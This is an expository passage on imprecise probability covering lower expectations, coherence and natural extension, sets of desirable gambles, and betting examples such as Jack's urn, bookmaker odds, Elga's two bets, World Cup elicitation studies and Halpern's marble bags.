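No comparably short list of axioms characterizes lower probabilities on events, and superadditivity alone is not enough. Suppose a function on the events of a three-state space gives each single state 0, each pair of states 0.8 and the whole space 1. It is superadditive, because a pair and the remaining state add up to only 0.8. But no probability measure gives every pair at least 0.8. Each state belongs to two pairs, so the probabilities of the three pairs sum to 2, and the bounds require at least 2.4.

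Halpern reports a condition that Anger and Lembcke (1985) found necessary and sufficient for a function P_* to be the lower probability of some set of probabilities, provided that P_* gives the whole space the value 1. If a finite collection of events covers each state in an event U exactly m + n times and every other state exactly m times, then the values of P_* on those events must sum to at most m + n·P_*(U).

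This condition follows from the axioms for gambles. The indicators of the events in the collection add up to m + n × (indicator of U), so by superadditivity the events' lower probabilities add up to at most the lower expectation of this gamble. Constant additivity and positive homogeneity make this lower expectation equal to m + n times the lower probability of U. In the example, the three pairs cover the whole space twice, so their lower probabilities can add up to at most 2.

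### Without monotonicity

The operator E(X) = 2X(1) − X(2), where X(1) and X(2) are the payoffs in the first two of three states, satisfies every rule on the longer list except monotonicity. It is additive and homogeneous, and adding a sure amount k to a bet changes its value by 2k − k = k. But it assigns −1 to a bet that pays 1 in the second state and 0 in the others, even though the holder of that bet cannot lose.

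Step 4 of the proof fails here because K has a single flat boundary. The only available weights, up to a common factor, are 2, −1 and 0, and a probability cannot be negative. The set M is empty, since a measure p in M would satisfy E_p(X) ≥ E(X) and E_p(−X) ≥ E(−X) for every gamble X. Together these force E_p(X) = E(X), so the second state would need probability −1.

Monotonicity can also fail for a rule that looks sensible, such as valuing a gamble on three equally likely states at its average minus k times its standard deviation. This rule is superadditive because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. It is also positively homogeneous and constant additive. The gamble (3, 0, 0) has average 1 and standard deviation √2. With k = 1 its value is −0.41, which is below its smallest payoff, 0. With k = 0.5 its value is 0.29.

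The rule is a lower expectation only when k is at most 1/√2, or about 0.707. Its weights form a disc centred on the uniform measure, with a radius proportional to k. The disc lies inside the triangle of all probability measures for small k and touches the triangle's sides at k = 1/√2. For larger k, it includes points with negative weights. Superadditivity, positive homogeneity and constant additivity thus guarantee a set of weights that sum to 1, and monotonicity makes those weights non-negative, so they are probabilities.

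### Different sets with the same operator

The three corners of the contamination triangle alone produce the same operator as the whole triangle, just as the 71 possible mixes of whole marbles gave the same values as the full range. Adding limit points doesn't change the infimum either. A set's convex closure is what we get by adding all mixtures of its members and then all limit points. Halpern and Pucella conclude that two sets with equal convex closures always produce the same operator. For closed convex sets, *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* states that the extreme points, which are not mixtures of other members, are enough to determine the operator.

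Two different closed convex sets never have the same operator. If p belongs to one set but not to the other, a hyperplane separates p from the other set, and this gives a gamble whose expectation under p is strictly below its lowest expectation over the other set. On a finite set of states, operators that obey the axioms therefore correspond one to one with non-empty closed convex sets of measures. The set M from the proof is the only closed convex set with the given operator, and it contains every other set with that operator.

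Some information is lost as a result. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.7. For bets on one toss, the operator is the same as for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A second independent toss distinguishes the two cases, because the probability that the tosses differ is 0.42 if the bias is 0.3 or 0.7, but 0.5 if the bias is 0.5.

We still cannot recover the independence of the tosses from the operator. The half-and-half mixture of the two measures describes picking one of the coins by lottery and tossing it twice. Under this mixture, heads has probability 0.5 on the first toss, but 0.29/0.5 = 0.58 on the second toss if the first was heads, so the tosses are dependent. The operator for two independent tosses with bias 0.3 or 0.7 is the same whether or not the set contains this mixture.

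An example from Walley shows that different sets of probabilities can have the same operator. Someone tosses a fair coin once and then places it by hand, either always to match the first result or always to show the opposite. One possible measure gives probability 1/2 each to two heads and two tails, and the other gives 1/2 each to the two orders of one head and one tail. Their half-and-half mixture gives all four results probability 1/4, as two independent fair tosses would. A person who knows that one of the two mechanisms is at work therefore has the same operator as a person who knows only that each toss is fair.

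Walley sees no practical significance in this loss as long as the set is used by itself, because both people have the same preferences between any two gambles. The difference can matter when new information arrives. If both learn that the tosses were independent, the person who knew only that each toss was fair is left with a single measure, which gives each result probability 1/4. The new information contradicts what the other person knew.

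Rules for choosing among three or more options can also distinguish the sets. Wheeler describes Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which allows an option if it has the highest expectation under at least one measure in the set. Suppose the options are a 1-dollar bet on heads, a 1-dollar bet on tails and a sure 60 cents. If the set contains only the biases 0.3 and 0.7, the rule excludes the sure amount, because one of the bets is worth 70 cents under either bias. If the set also contains every bias in between, the rule allows the sure amount, because at 0.5 each bet is worth only 50 cents. Maxmin expected utility picks the sure amount in both cases, since it uses only the lower expectation. How serious the loss is therefore depends on whether Levi's rule or maxmin is right.

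The lower expectation also doesn't show whether the set includes its boundary. "Heads is more probable than tails" and "heads is at least as probable as tails" give sets that differ only in that the second includes probability 1/2 for heads. Under both, the gamble that pays 1 on heads and −1 on tails has lower expectation 0.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the theory usually covers bounded gambles, and the infimum replaces the smallest payoff. The proof has the same outline but uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the hyperplane argument to infinite-dimensional spaces. In such spaces a convex set may have no supporting hyperplane at some boundary point. K has one at every boundary point because its interior is nonempty. Every gamble close to the constant 1 has a positive infimum and so belongs to K.

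The measures the proof produces are finitely additive, meaning their probabilities add up for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, but not necessarily for infinitely many. Miranda states the one-to-one match for convex sets of such measures that are closed in the weak-* topology, where measures converge if their expectations of every gamble converge.

Sometimes every measure in M is finitely additive but not countably additive. Let the states be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let E(X) be the limit, as n grows, of the infimum of X over the states beyond n. This operator obeys all the axioms. A bet on any finite set of states has lower and upper expectation 0, because its payoff is 0 from some state onwards. Every measure in M must therefore give each state probability 0 and the whole space probability 1. A countably additive measure cannot do this, because the probabilities of the individual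 states would have to sum to 1.

A continuity condition excludes this case. It requires that whenever a sequence of gambles rises to a gamble X state by state, their values rise to E(X). The bets on the first n states rise to the constant 1, so their values must tend to 1. Each measure in M gives the first n states at least that much probability, so no probability can escape to infinity. But countably additive measures can produce the operator even when the condition fails. In the contamination model on infinitely many states, a bet on the first n states is never worth more than 0.8, which violates the condition. The operator still comes from countably additive measures, namely the mixtures of a countably additive P₀ with a measure concentrated on a single state, for every choice of that state.

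Another solution is to restrict the gambles. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers continuous gambles on a compact metric space. It shows that the upper expectations of a countable sequence of gambles, chosen so that every continuous gamble has members of the sequence arbitrarily close to it, determine a unique closed convex set of countably additive measures. The set consists of all measures under which no gamble in the sequence has an expectation above its stated upper value. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, every monotone, additive operator on the continuous gambles that gives constants their own value is the expectation of a countably additive measure, so measures that are only finitely additive do not cause trouble. The states 1, 2, 3 and so on become a compact space if we add a state at infinity. For gambles that are continuous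 on the larger space, the limit operator above is the payoff in the added state, and its measure gives that state probability 1. Caprio and colleagues note that this setting is narrower than Walley's.

*Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) considers gambles on arbitrary topological spaces, with non-negative payoffs that may be infinite. The gambles are the lower semicontinuous ones, for which the states where the payoff exceeds any given amount form an open set. The operators, which the paper calls previsions, are positively homogeneous and satisfy Scott-continuity, a version of the rising-gambles condition that includes monotonicity. Goubault-Larrecq had already shown that, on every topological space, the superadditive previsions correspond one to one with certain compact convex sets of additive previsions.

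The new results drop superadditivity. Every prevision is the infimum of a family of subadditive ones, which behave like upper expectations, and under mild conditions on the space it is also the supremum of a family of superadditive ones. For example, the middle payoff of three is monotone and positively homogeneous but not superadditive, because the gambles (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are each worth 1 and their sum (2, 1, 1) is also worth only 1. No single set of measures therefore has this operator as its lower expectation. It is instead the largest of three lower expectations, one for each pair of states. Each is the smaller payoff in its pair, which is the lower expectation over all measures confined to that pair.

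## A bettor who buys and sells at different prices

Smith, Williams and Walley interpreted the last section's operators as betting behavior, reading L(X) as the highest price at which a person will buy the gamble X. This interpretation uses only the trades the person will accept and does not assume a set of probabilities.

De Finetti had already treated expectation as a price, but he used the same price for buying and selling. As Wheeler describes it, a person names a fair price for a gamble, and an opponent then decides whether the person buys or sells at that price, and in what quantity. Someone who names 70 cents for a ticket that pays 1 euro if a proposition is true must be ready to either buy or issue the ticket at that price. If the person's prices violate the rules of probability, the opponent can combine trades so that the person loses money whatever happens.

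Smith and Williams let the person name two prices, for example a highest buying price of 30 cents and a lowest selling price of 70 cents. At prices between the two, the person has no duty to trade and, Wheeler adds, no duty to abstain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley thought most models of this kind record only some of a person's dispositions to bet. A recorded buying price of 30 cents therefore doesn't mean that the person would refuse to pay 35, and a wide gap may come from ignorance or a questionnaire that stopped early.

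The buying price L(X) is a supremum, so the person will buy X at any price below it. The theory does not specify whether they will buy at exactly L(X).

### Which gambles to accept

Buying X at a price a is itself a gamble, X − a, and selling X at a price s is the gamble s − X. Any question about prices is therefore a question about which gambles to accept. Williams began with this more basic question, as Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, point out. Writers on the subject call the gambles a person accepts "desirable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four rules for them:

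- Accept any gamble that gains in every state.
- Refuse any gamble that loses in every state.
- If you accept a gamble, accept every positive multiple of it.
- If you accept two gambles, accept their sum.

Let L(X) be the supremum of the prices a at which the person accepts X − a. Walley's three axioms follow from the rules:

- **Lower bound.** If a is below the smallest payoff of X, then X − a gains in every state, so the person accepts it. Hence L(X) is at least the smallest payoff.
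- **Positive homogeneity.** For c > 0, the gamble cX − ca is c times X − a, and X − a is 1/c times cX − ca. The person accepts both or neither, so L(cX) = cL(X).
- **Superadditivity.** If the person buys X at a and Y at b, the rule for sums makes X + Y − (a + b) acceptable. Letting a and b approach L(X) and L(Y) gives L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

Constant additivity and monotonicity follow from these three axioms, as shown in the last section. Refusing sure losses keeps the prices finite, because a bettor who does so never pays more than the largest payoff of X. Together with the rule for sums, this refusal also keeps the buying price from exceeding the selling price. A bettor who bought X at 60 and sold it at 50 would lose 10 whatever happened.

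De Finetti in effect also assumed that a person who is unwilling to buy at some price must be happy to sell at it. The buying and selling prices then coincide, so L(−X) = −L(X). Applying superadditivity to −X and −Y gives −L(X + Y) ≥ −L(X) − L(Y), or L(X + Y) ≤ L(X) + L(Y). Together with the original inequality, this makes L additive. So ordinary expectation is lower expectation with the added requirement of a single price for buying and selling, which Smith dropped. By the envelope theorem from the last section, a person whose prices follow the four rules trades as if each price were the minimum expectation over a set of measures, whether or not the person has such a set in mind.

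### Jack and the urn

Miranda illustrates the theory with Jack, a television contestant who is about to draw a ball from an urn of green, red and black balls. Prize F pays 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Prize G pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black.

Suppose Jack would pay 5,000 for F and 5,500 for G. Buying both would cost him 10,500. Together they return 10,000 on green or red and 9,000 on black, so he would lose at least 500 whichever color he draws.

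In general, let a person name buying prices b₁, …, bₙ for the gambles X₁, …, Xₙ. Selling a gamble at s counts as buying its negative at −s. The prices avoid sure loss if, for all non-negative quantities λ₁, …, λₙ,

max [λ₁(X₁ − b₁) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − bₙ)] ≥ 0

where the maximum is over the states. In other words, every combination of purchases at these prices leaves at least one state in which the person doesn't lose.

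Jack reconsiders. He will now pay 5,000 for F and 4,000 for G, and he will sell G for 6,000 but not for less.

| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy F at 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Buy G at 4,000 | −4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sell G at 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | −3,000 |
| Sell G at 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

None of the three trades that Jack accepts loses money on red, so no combination of them can lose for sure. Yet his prices are inconsistent. Selling G at 5,000 pays the same as buying F at 5,000 on green and red, and 1,000 euros more on black. Jack accepts that purchase, so he should also accept selling G at any price above 5,000, but he refuses to sell it below 6,000.

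Coherence rules out such contradictions. Prices are coherent if, for every gamble X₀ on the list and all non-negative quantities λ₀, …, λₙ,

max [λ₁(X₁ − b₁) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − bₙ) − λ₀(X₀ − b₀)] ≥ 0

If the maximum were negative, the person could raise the price b₀ slightly and buying X₀ would still be better in every state than a combination the person already accepts. Setting λ₀ to 0 gives the condition for avoiding sure loss, so coherent prices avoid sure loss. For Jack, subtracting one sale of G from one purchase of F gives F + G − 11,000, which is −1,000 on green, −1,000 on red and −2,000 on black. The maximum is −1,000, so his selling price for G is 1,000 too high.

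### Prices for gambles not yet priced

The host now offers Jack a third prize, T, which pays 2,000 on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black. Jack has named no price for it, but his prices for F and G already commit him to one. The natural extension L(X) is the highest price μ for which some non-negative quantities λ₁, …, λₙ satisfy

X − μ ≥ λ₁(X₁ − b₁) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − bₙ)

in every state. The right-hand side is a combination of trades that the person accepts, and buying X at μ is at least as good.

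For T, with λ₁ units of F and λ₂ units of G, this is a linear programme, the problem of making a linear quantity as large as possible under linear constraints. We maximise μ subject to λ₁ ≥ 0, λ₂ ≥ 0 and one constraint for each colour:

- Green: μ ≤ 2,000 − 5,000λ₁ + 4,000λ₂
- Red: μ ≤ 3,000 − 1,000λ₂
- Black: μ ≤ 4,000 + 5,000λ₁ − 5,000λ₂

If Jack uses neither earlier price, the green constraint limits μ to 2,000. Raising λ₂ relaxes the green constraint and tightens the red one until, at λ₂ = 0.2, both allow 2,800. The black constraint then allows 3,000, so λ₁ can stay at 0. Adding one fifth of the green constraint to four fifths of the red one shows that no other choice does better. The λ₂ terms cancel, leaving μ ≤ 2,800 − 1,000λ₁, so μ cannot exceed 2,800.

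Jack should therefore be willing to pay any price below 2,800 for T. Buying T for 2,800 gains −800, 200 and 1,200 on the three colours, which is at least as much on every colour as the −800, 200 and 1,000 he gains from buying a fifth of G for 800. His selling price for T follows from F in the same way, because selling T for 3,000 gains 1,000, 0 and −1,000, the same as buying a fifth of F for 1,000.

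The weights in the check, 1/5 on green and 4/5 on red, form a probability measure. They describe an urn of ten balls, two green and eight red, for which T has an expectation of 2,800. Miranda lists twelve urns of ten balls that fit Jack's prices for F and G, meaning that each prize has an expectation at or above its buying price. The urn with two green balls is one of them, and it gives T the lowest expectation of the twelve.

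The natural extension also repairs prices that are incoherent but avoid sure loss. Applied to Jack's second set of prices, it lowers the selling price of G from 6,000 to 5,000 and leaves the other two unchanged. It is the most cautious repair, because every other coherent set of prices that respects his commitments has buying prices at least as high. It cannot repair prices that incur a sure loss. With his original prices, Jack can buy F and G any number of times and lose at least 500 each time, so buying T at any price, however high, is better than some combination he accepts, and the natural extension is infinite.

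### A bookmaker's odds

Bookmakers quote prices of this kind. *Evaluating Betting Odds and Free Coupons Using Desirability* (Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes, 2019) treats each of a bookmaker's odds as a gamble that the bookmaker accepts. At odds of a/b, a customer who stakes b pounds gets the stake back plus a pounds if the outcome occurs, so a ticket that pays 1 pound costs b/(a + b) pounds. The bookmaker avoids sure loss exactly when the prices of such tickets on all outcomes add up to at least 1 pound.

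In one example, a bookmaker offers odds of 3/4 on a win, 13/5 on a draw and 16/5 on a loss. Tickets that pay 1 cost 0.571, 0.278 and 0.238 at these odds. The prices add up to 1.087, so customers can't make a sure profit, and the extra 8.7 per cent is the bookmaker's margin. Natural extension also gives the bookmaker a buying price for the ticket on a win. Selling the tickets on a draw and a loss brings in 0.516 and costs 1 if the team fails to win, which is the same trade as buying the ticket on a win for 0.484. The bookmaker therefore buys that ticket at 0.484 and sells it at 0.571, although the odds show only the selling price.

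Free bets can turn such odds into a sure loss for the bookmaker. Suppose the bookmaker gives a customer a free 5-pound stake, and pays out the winnings on it but not the stake itself. If the customer bets it on the team losing, a successful bet pays 16 pounds. The customer can then stake 9.14 pounds on a win and 4.44 on a draw, each of which also pays 16 pounds if it succeeds. The customer spends 13.58 pounds and collects 16 whatever the result. Nakharutai and colleagues examined real odds and coupons and found that the odds alone avoided sure loss, but that some combinations with coupons guaranteed the customer a gain.

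### Must one accept the package?

All of this rests on the rules for multiples and sums, and the rule for multiples requires utility to be linear in the stakes. Miranda gives Jack 50,000 euros in winnings before he plays because a euro is worth about the same to him throughout only if the stakes are small compared with his wealth. A person who pays 40 euros for a chance of 100 may sensibly refuse to pay 40,000 for the same chance of 100,000. One response is to state payoffs in units of utility instead of money. *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2017) extends the theory to people whose utilities are themselves imprecise. Another response is to give up homogeneity at large stakes, as in the later case of a bank's capital.

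A different objection to the rule for sums is that Jack's willingness to make each trade separately may not commit him to making both. His first prices, 5,000 and 5,500, guarantee a loss only if he buys both prizes, not if the host lets him buy just one.

*The CWI World Cup Competition* (Quaeghebeur, Wesseling and colleagues, 2017) justifies combining acceptable gambles by assuming that utility is linear, but that assumption isn't enough by itself. Consider an optimist with linear utility who thinks a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and values every gamble at its upper expectation. The optimist would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads, and 90 cents for the same ticket on tails. Together the tickets cost 1.80 dollars and pay exactly 1 dollar, a sure loss of 80 cents. The optimist avoids this loss by taking existing holdings into account. For someone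 who already has the heads ticket, adding the tails ticket raises the upper expectation of the combined holdings only from 0.9 to 1, so the optimist offers at most 10 cents for it.

A person who uses lower expectations doesn't have to revise prices downwards in this way. By superadditivity, L(X + Y) − L(X) ≥ L(Y), so Y is worth at least as much to someone who holds X as it is alone. Prices set one at a time therefore remain safe when the bets are combined. The objection is weaker against a bookmaker, who posts prices for everyone and can't choose which bets a customer combines, than against someone who answers one offer at a time. For the second person, the price argument doesn't establish the rule for sums unless caution is already assumed.

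### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects the theory and argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for each proposition. It starts with a case that seems to favour imprecision. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? A range such as 10 to 80 per cent looks more reasonable than any single figure.

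Let H be a proposition with this range. Someone offers you bet A, which loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false, and then immediately offers you bet B, which wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. You know in advance that both offers are coming, your opinion about H doesn't change between them, and you care only about money. Accepting both bets gains you 5 dollars whether or not H is true, so rejecting both is a mistake.

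A person with one probability p for H never makes the mistake of rejecting both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every p meets at least one of these conditions. With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the lower expectation of A is −5 and that of B is −7.5, so you may reject each bet, even though their sum has a lower expectation of 5. This can happen because lower expectation is superadditive, and Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range, however narrow.

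Could a better decision rule avoid the trap? Elga considers several.

- **Bet according to the midpoint of the range.** You would then value a 100-dollar ticket on H at exactly 45 dollars, which is as arbitrary as the single probability you wanted to avoid.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** If you reject A, your range shrinks to 60–80 per cent and you accept B. But then choosing to wear a rain poncho would have to make you more confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
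- **Plan ahead, or judge sequences of choices as a whole.** Rejecting A would then commit you to accepting B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she has rejected A or never heard of it, accepting B has the same consequences for her, so rationality can't demand it in one case and not in the other.

One reply is to accept the result. Wheeler writes that someone with separate buying and selling prices must avoid sure loss but may forgo a sure gain. This fits the rules for desirable gambles, which require you to accept A + B if someone offers it as a single gamble, but don't require you to accept A or B separately. This reply is less convincing for a person who knows that both A and B will be offered.

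A stronger reply came from Elga himself. In 2010 he had counted maxmin expected utility among the rules that permit rejecting both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) withdraws this, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Someone who maximises lower expectation and looks ahead should accept A and then B. If she accepts A, adding B raises her lower expectation from −5 to 5, so she would accept B too. If she rejects A, she would also reject B, whose lower expectation alone is −7.5, and end with nothing. Sally's case is no objection, since this rule treats B the same way whether she has rejected A or never heard of it. It treats B differently only if she holds A, and then the consequences are different.

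Elga concedes that his argument doesn't count against this rule, so it doesn't rule out imprecise probabilities in general. It still counts against rules that leave each bet optional, such as Levi's and some of Walley's, though Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Elga also mentions a problem with maxmin, which is that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

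### Asking people for their prices

Walley tested the approach during the 1982 football World Cup, when 17 academics gave lower and upper probabilities for the results of matches and he arranged bets between pairs of them. Quaeghebeur and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 with 80 participants, using a website. Participants marked which gambles on a win, draw or loss they would accept, and the software computed the natural extension as they went, which stopped them from accepting a sure loss.

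Only about 20 per cent of the 194 match assessments were complete enough to amount to a single probability measure. The few participants who nearly always gave complete assessments all lost more than they won. However, the incentives may have encouraged caution, because participants promised to pay their losses to the Red Cross or Red Crescent but did not receive their winnings. Many also found the interface too complicated.

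Álvarez Reyero and Miranda (2023), in *The World Cup Football Revisited*, went back to asking for probability intervals at the 2022 World Cup and let participants contradict themselves. They collected 2,143 valid predictions from 50 people, only seven of whom already knew about imprecise probabilities. Of these predictions, 78.5 per cent avoided sure loss and 52.8 per cent were coherent.

About a quarter of the predictions therefore avoided sure loss without being coherent, which is easy to do by accident. Suppose someone gives a win a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, a draw 0.2 to 0.3 and a loss 0.1 to 0.2. Several probability measures fit these intervals, so there is no sure loss. But a draw and a loss have a combined probability of at least 0.3, so a win can't have a probability above 0.7, and the upper bound of 0.8 is incoherent. Most people don't check such sums, and coherence is better understood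 as a standard for correcting people's prices than as a description of them.

Participants gave more precise predictions as the tournament went on, but the intervals they did give stayed about 0.2 wide. This too is weak evidence about their real buying and selling prices, because the game rewarded strategy. Two players bet against each other only if their intervals for an outcome did not overlap. Álvarez Reyero and Miranda show that for any opponent's prediction there is a precise one that can't lose points to it, usually one that gives two of the three outcomes probability 0. Since the 2022 rules gave people this reason to be extreme, and the 2014 rules gave them a reason to be vague, neither experiment measures how imprecise people's opinions are.

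### Prices in recent work

The price reading is also useful where nobody needs to report an opinion. *Allowing for Imprecision in the Game-theoretic Characterisation of the Poisson Process* (Erreygers, 2026) applies it to events that arrive at random over time, such as calls to a switchboard. A forecaster states only that the rate lies between two bounds, say two and three calls an hour. For a two-hour period, a trader may then pay 6 to receive the number of calls, or receive 4 and pay out the number of calls. The upper expectation of any payoff that depends on the calls is the infimum of the starting capital with which the trader can be sure of matching that payoff in the long run by such bets. If the two bounds are equal, the buying and selling prices are also equal, and the model reduces to the ordinary Poisson process.

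*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) applies the idea to a regulator who can test an AI provider's service but can't look inside it. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences, each of which caps the provider's price according to the test results, so a licence is a gamble on those results. The fee must be at least the upper expectation of every licence over the set of non-compliant distributions of results, so that providers who break the rules stay out. For compliant providers to enter, each must find some licence worth more than the fee.

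Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a closed convex set. Suppose a provider must score above 70 per cent on each of two tasks. One model scores 90 and 60, another scores 60 and 90, and both fail. A provider who sends each query to one of them at random scores 75 on both tasks and passes without improving either model. The regulator can close this loophole by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure, but that also shuts out a provider whose single model scores 75 on both tasks. If every pair of scores from 0 to 100 is possible, only providers whose two scores add up to more than 170 would get in. The result assumes that providers know how their own systems perform and enter only when they expect a profit, so a provider willing to lose money could still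 enter.

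## Two bags that lower probabilities cannot tell apart

Suppose a person names a buying and a selling price for a ticket on every event, where a ticket pays 1 dollar if its event happens. If the prices come from a single probability measure, they also fix the prices of all other gambles. If they come from a set of measures, they may not, as Halpern shows with two bags, each holding 100 red, blue and yellow marbles.

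The capped bag has at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones. The matched bag has exactly as many blue marbles as yellow ones. We know nothing else about either bag. If b and y are the probabilities of blue and yellow, red has probability 1 − b − y. For the capped bag, b and y can be any two numbers from 0 to 0.5. For the matched bag they must also be equal, so every measure that fits the matched bag also fits the capped one.

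| Event | Probability | Lower probability, either bag | Upper probability, either bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 − b − y | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or blue | 1 − y | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | b + y | 0 | 1 |

Every event has the same lower and upper probabilities for both bags because two mixes, 100 red marbles or 50 blue and 50 yellow, fit both descriptions. For each event, one of these mixes gives the lowest probability and the other gives the highest.

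Now let D be the gamble that pays 1 dollar on blue, costs 1 dollar on yellow and pays nothing on red. Its expectation is b − y. In the matched bag this is 0 under every measure, so L(D) = U(D) = 0. In the capped bag it ranges from −0.5, with 50 yellow marbles and no blue ones, to 0.5, with the colours reversed. (Halpern prints −1 and 1 for the capped bag, but an expectation of −1 would need 100 yellow marbles.)

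The difference affects what people choose. Suppose someone offers 10 cents for taking on D. A person who maximises lower expectation accepts if the bag is the matched one, where D plus the 10 cents has a lower expectation of 0.10, and refuses if it is the capped one, where the lower expectation is −0.40. The bags also differ if we learn that the marble is not red. The lower probability of blue then becomes 1/2 for the matched bag and 0 for the capped bag, which may contain no blue marbles.

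### What the event prices leave open

The ticket prices still set a minimum for L(D). D plus a sure dollar pays 2 on blue, 1 on red and 0 on yellow, the same as one ticket on blue and one on "red or blue". By superadditivity the pair is worth at least 0 + 0.5, so L(D) is at least −0.5. For the capped bag, L(D) is exactly −0.5 because one mix, 50 red and 50 yellow, is worst for both tickets. In the matched bag, the worst mix for the blue ticket is all red, and the worst for "red or blue" is 50 blue and 50 yellow. No single mix is worst for both, so the pair is worth more than the two tickets' separate values added together.

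Walley gives an example in which ordinary judgements about a football match lead to the same loss of information. Someone thinks the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The probability measures that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2. At another, a win has 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each, and at the third corner all three results are equally likely. So the lower probabilities of the three results are 1/3, 1/4 and 0, and the upper probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3.

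If we keep only these six bounds, other measures also satisfy them, including (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which makes a draw more probable than a win. A gamble that pays 1 on a win and −1 on a draw has lower expectation 0 under the original judgements and −1/6 under the bounds. Bounds on single events cannot express "a win is at least as probable as a draw". Requiring the lower probability of a win to be at least the upper probability of a draw is too strong, since the judgements allow a probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, though not both at once. With lower expectations, the judgement is L(win − draw) ≥ 0, where "win" and "draw" stand for the indicator gambles.

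Both examples compare two events, but the loss does not depend on such a comparison. Halpern and Pucella use three measures on the states 1, 2 and 3 and then add a fourth. The gamble X pays 1, 2 and 3 in those states.

| Measure | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expectation of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 21/8 |
| p₂ | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 14/8 |
| p₃ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 13/8 |
| p₄ | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 11/8 |

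With the first three measures, every single state has lower probability 0 and every pair has 3/8. Adding p₄ changes none of these numbers, because it gives the states the same three probabilities in a different order, but it reduces the lower expectation of X from 13/8 to 11/8. Three states have only six events besides the impossible and the certain one, so a lower probability consists of six numbers, while a closed convex set of measures can have any number of corners. Some lower probabilities do determine the lower expectation if it must also be additive for comonotonic gambles, as in the later example of an unreliable witness.

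The bags have the same lower probabilities for events about colour alone, but lower probabilities can distinguish them if the events also involve a suitable randomising device. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin independently of the draw from the bag. The event "heads and blue, or tails and not yellow" has probability b/2 + (1 − y)/2, which equals 0.5 + (b − y)/2. Its lower probability is 0.5 for the matched bag and 0.25 for the capped one. With a device that can produce any probability, the same method turns any gamble with payoffs between 0 and 1 into an event whose probability is the gamble's expectation.

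### Simple inequalities that are not enough

A list of numbers for events can be superadditive even if no set of measures produces it. The earlier function that gave each of three states 0 and each pair 0.8 is an example.

That function does violate the limit on hedging from the bag of marbles, which for two events that cannot both happen becomes:

L(A or B) ≤ L(A) + U(B) ≤ U(A or B)

If A and B are single states, the left-hand side is 0.8. By conjugacy, U(B) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the middle term is only 0.2. Superadditivity, conjugacy and these inequalities may therefore be enough together.

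For three states they are. *Combinatorial description of facets of the cone of exact games* (Studený and Kratochvíl, 2025) gives a minimal list of six inequalities for states a, b and c. The only other conditions are that no value is negative and that the whole space has the value 1. Writing ab for "a or b", three of the inequalities have the form L(a) + L(b) ≤ L(ab), which is superadditivity. The other three have the form L(ac) + L(bc) ≤ 1 + L(c). Since U(a) = 1 − L(bc), this is the same as L(ac) ≤ L(c) + U(a), the left-hand inequality above.

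With four states the simple inequalities no longer suffice. Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, start from four measures:

| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| q₂ | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| q₃ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| q₄ | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The pairs ab, ac and bc each have upper probability 0.5, and the triple abc has upper probability 0.75, which it reaches under q₁. If we raise the upper probability of abc to 0.85 and leave every other upper probability unchanged, the lower probability of d falls from 0.25 to 0.15 by conjugacy.

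All the simple inequalities still hold. The tightest one for abc requires U(abc) ≤ U(ab) + U(c) = 1/2 + 3/8 = 0.875, so raising U(abc) by less than 1/8 does not violate it. Halpern and Pucella prove that five longer inequalities, modelled on the inclusion–exclusion rule for overlapping events, follow from the simple ones, so adding them would not rule out the new numbers either.

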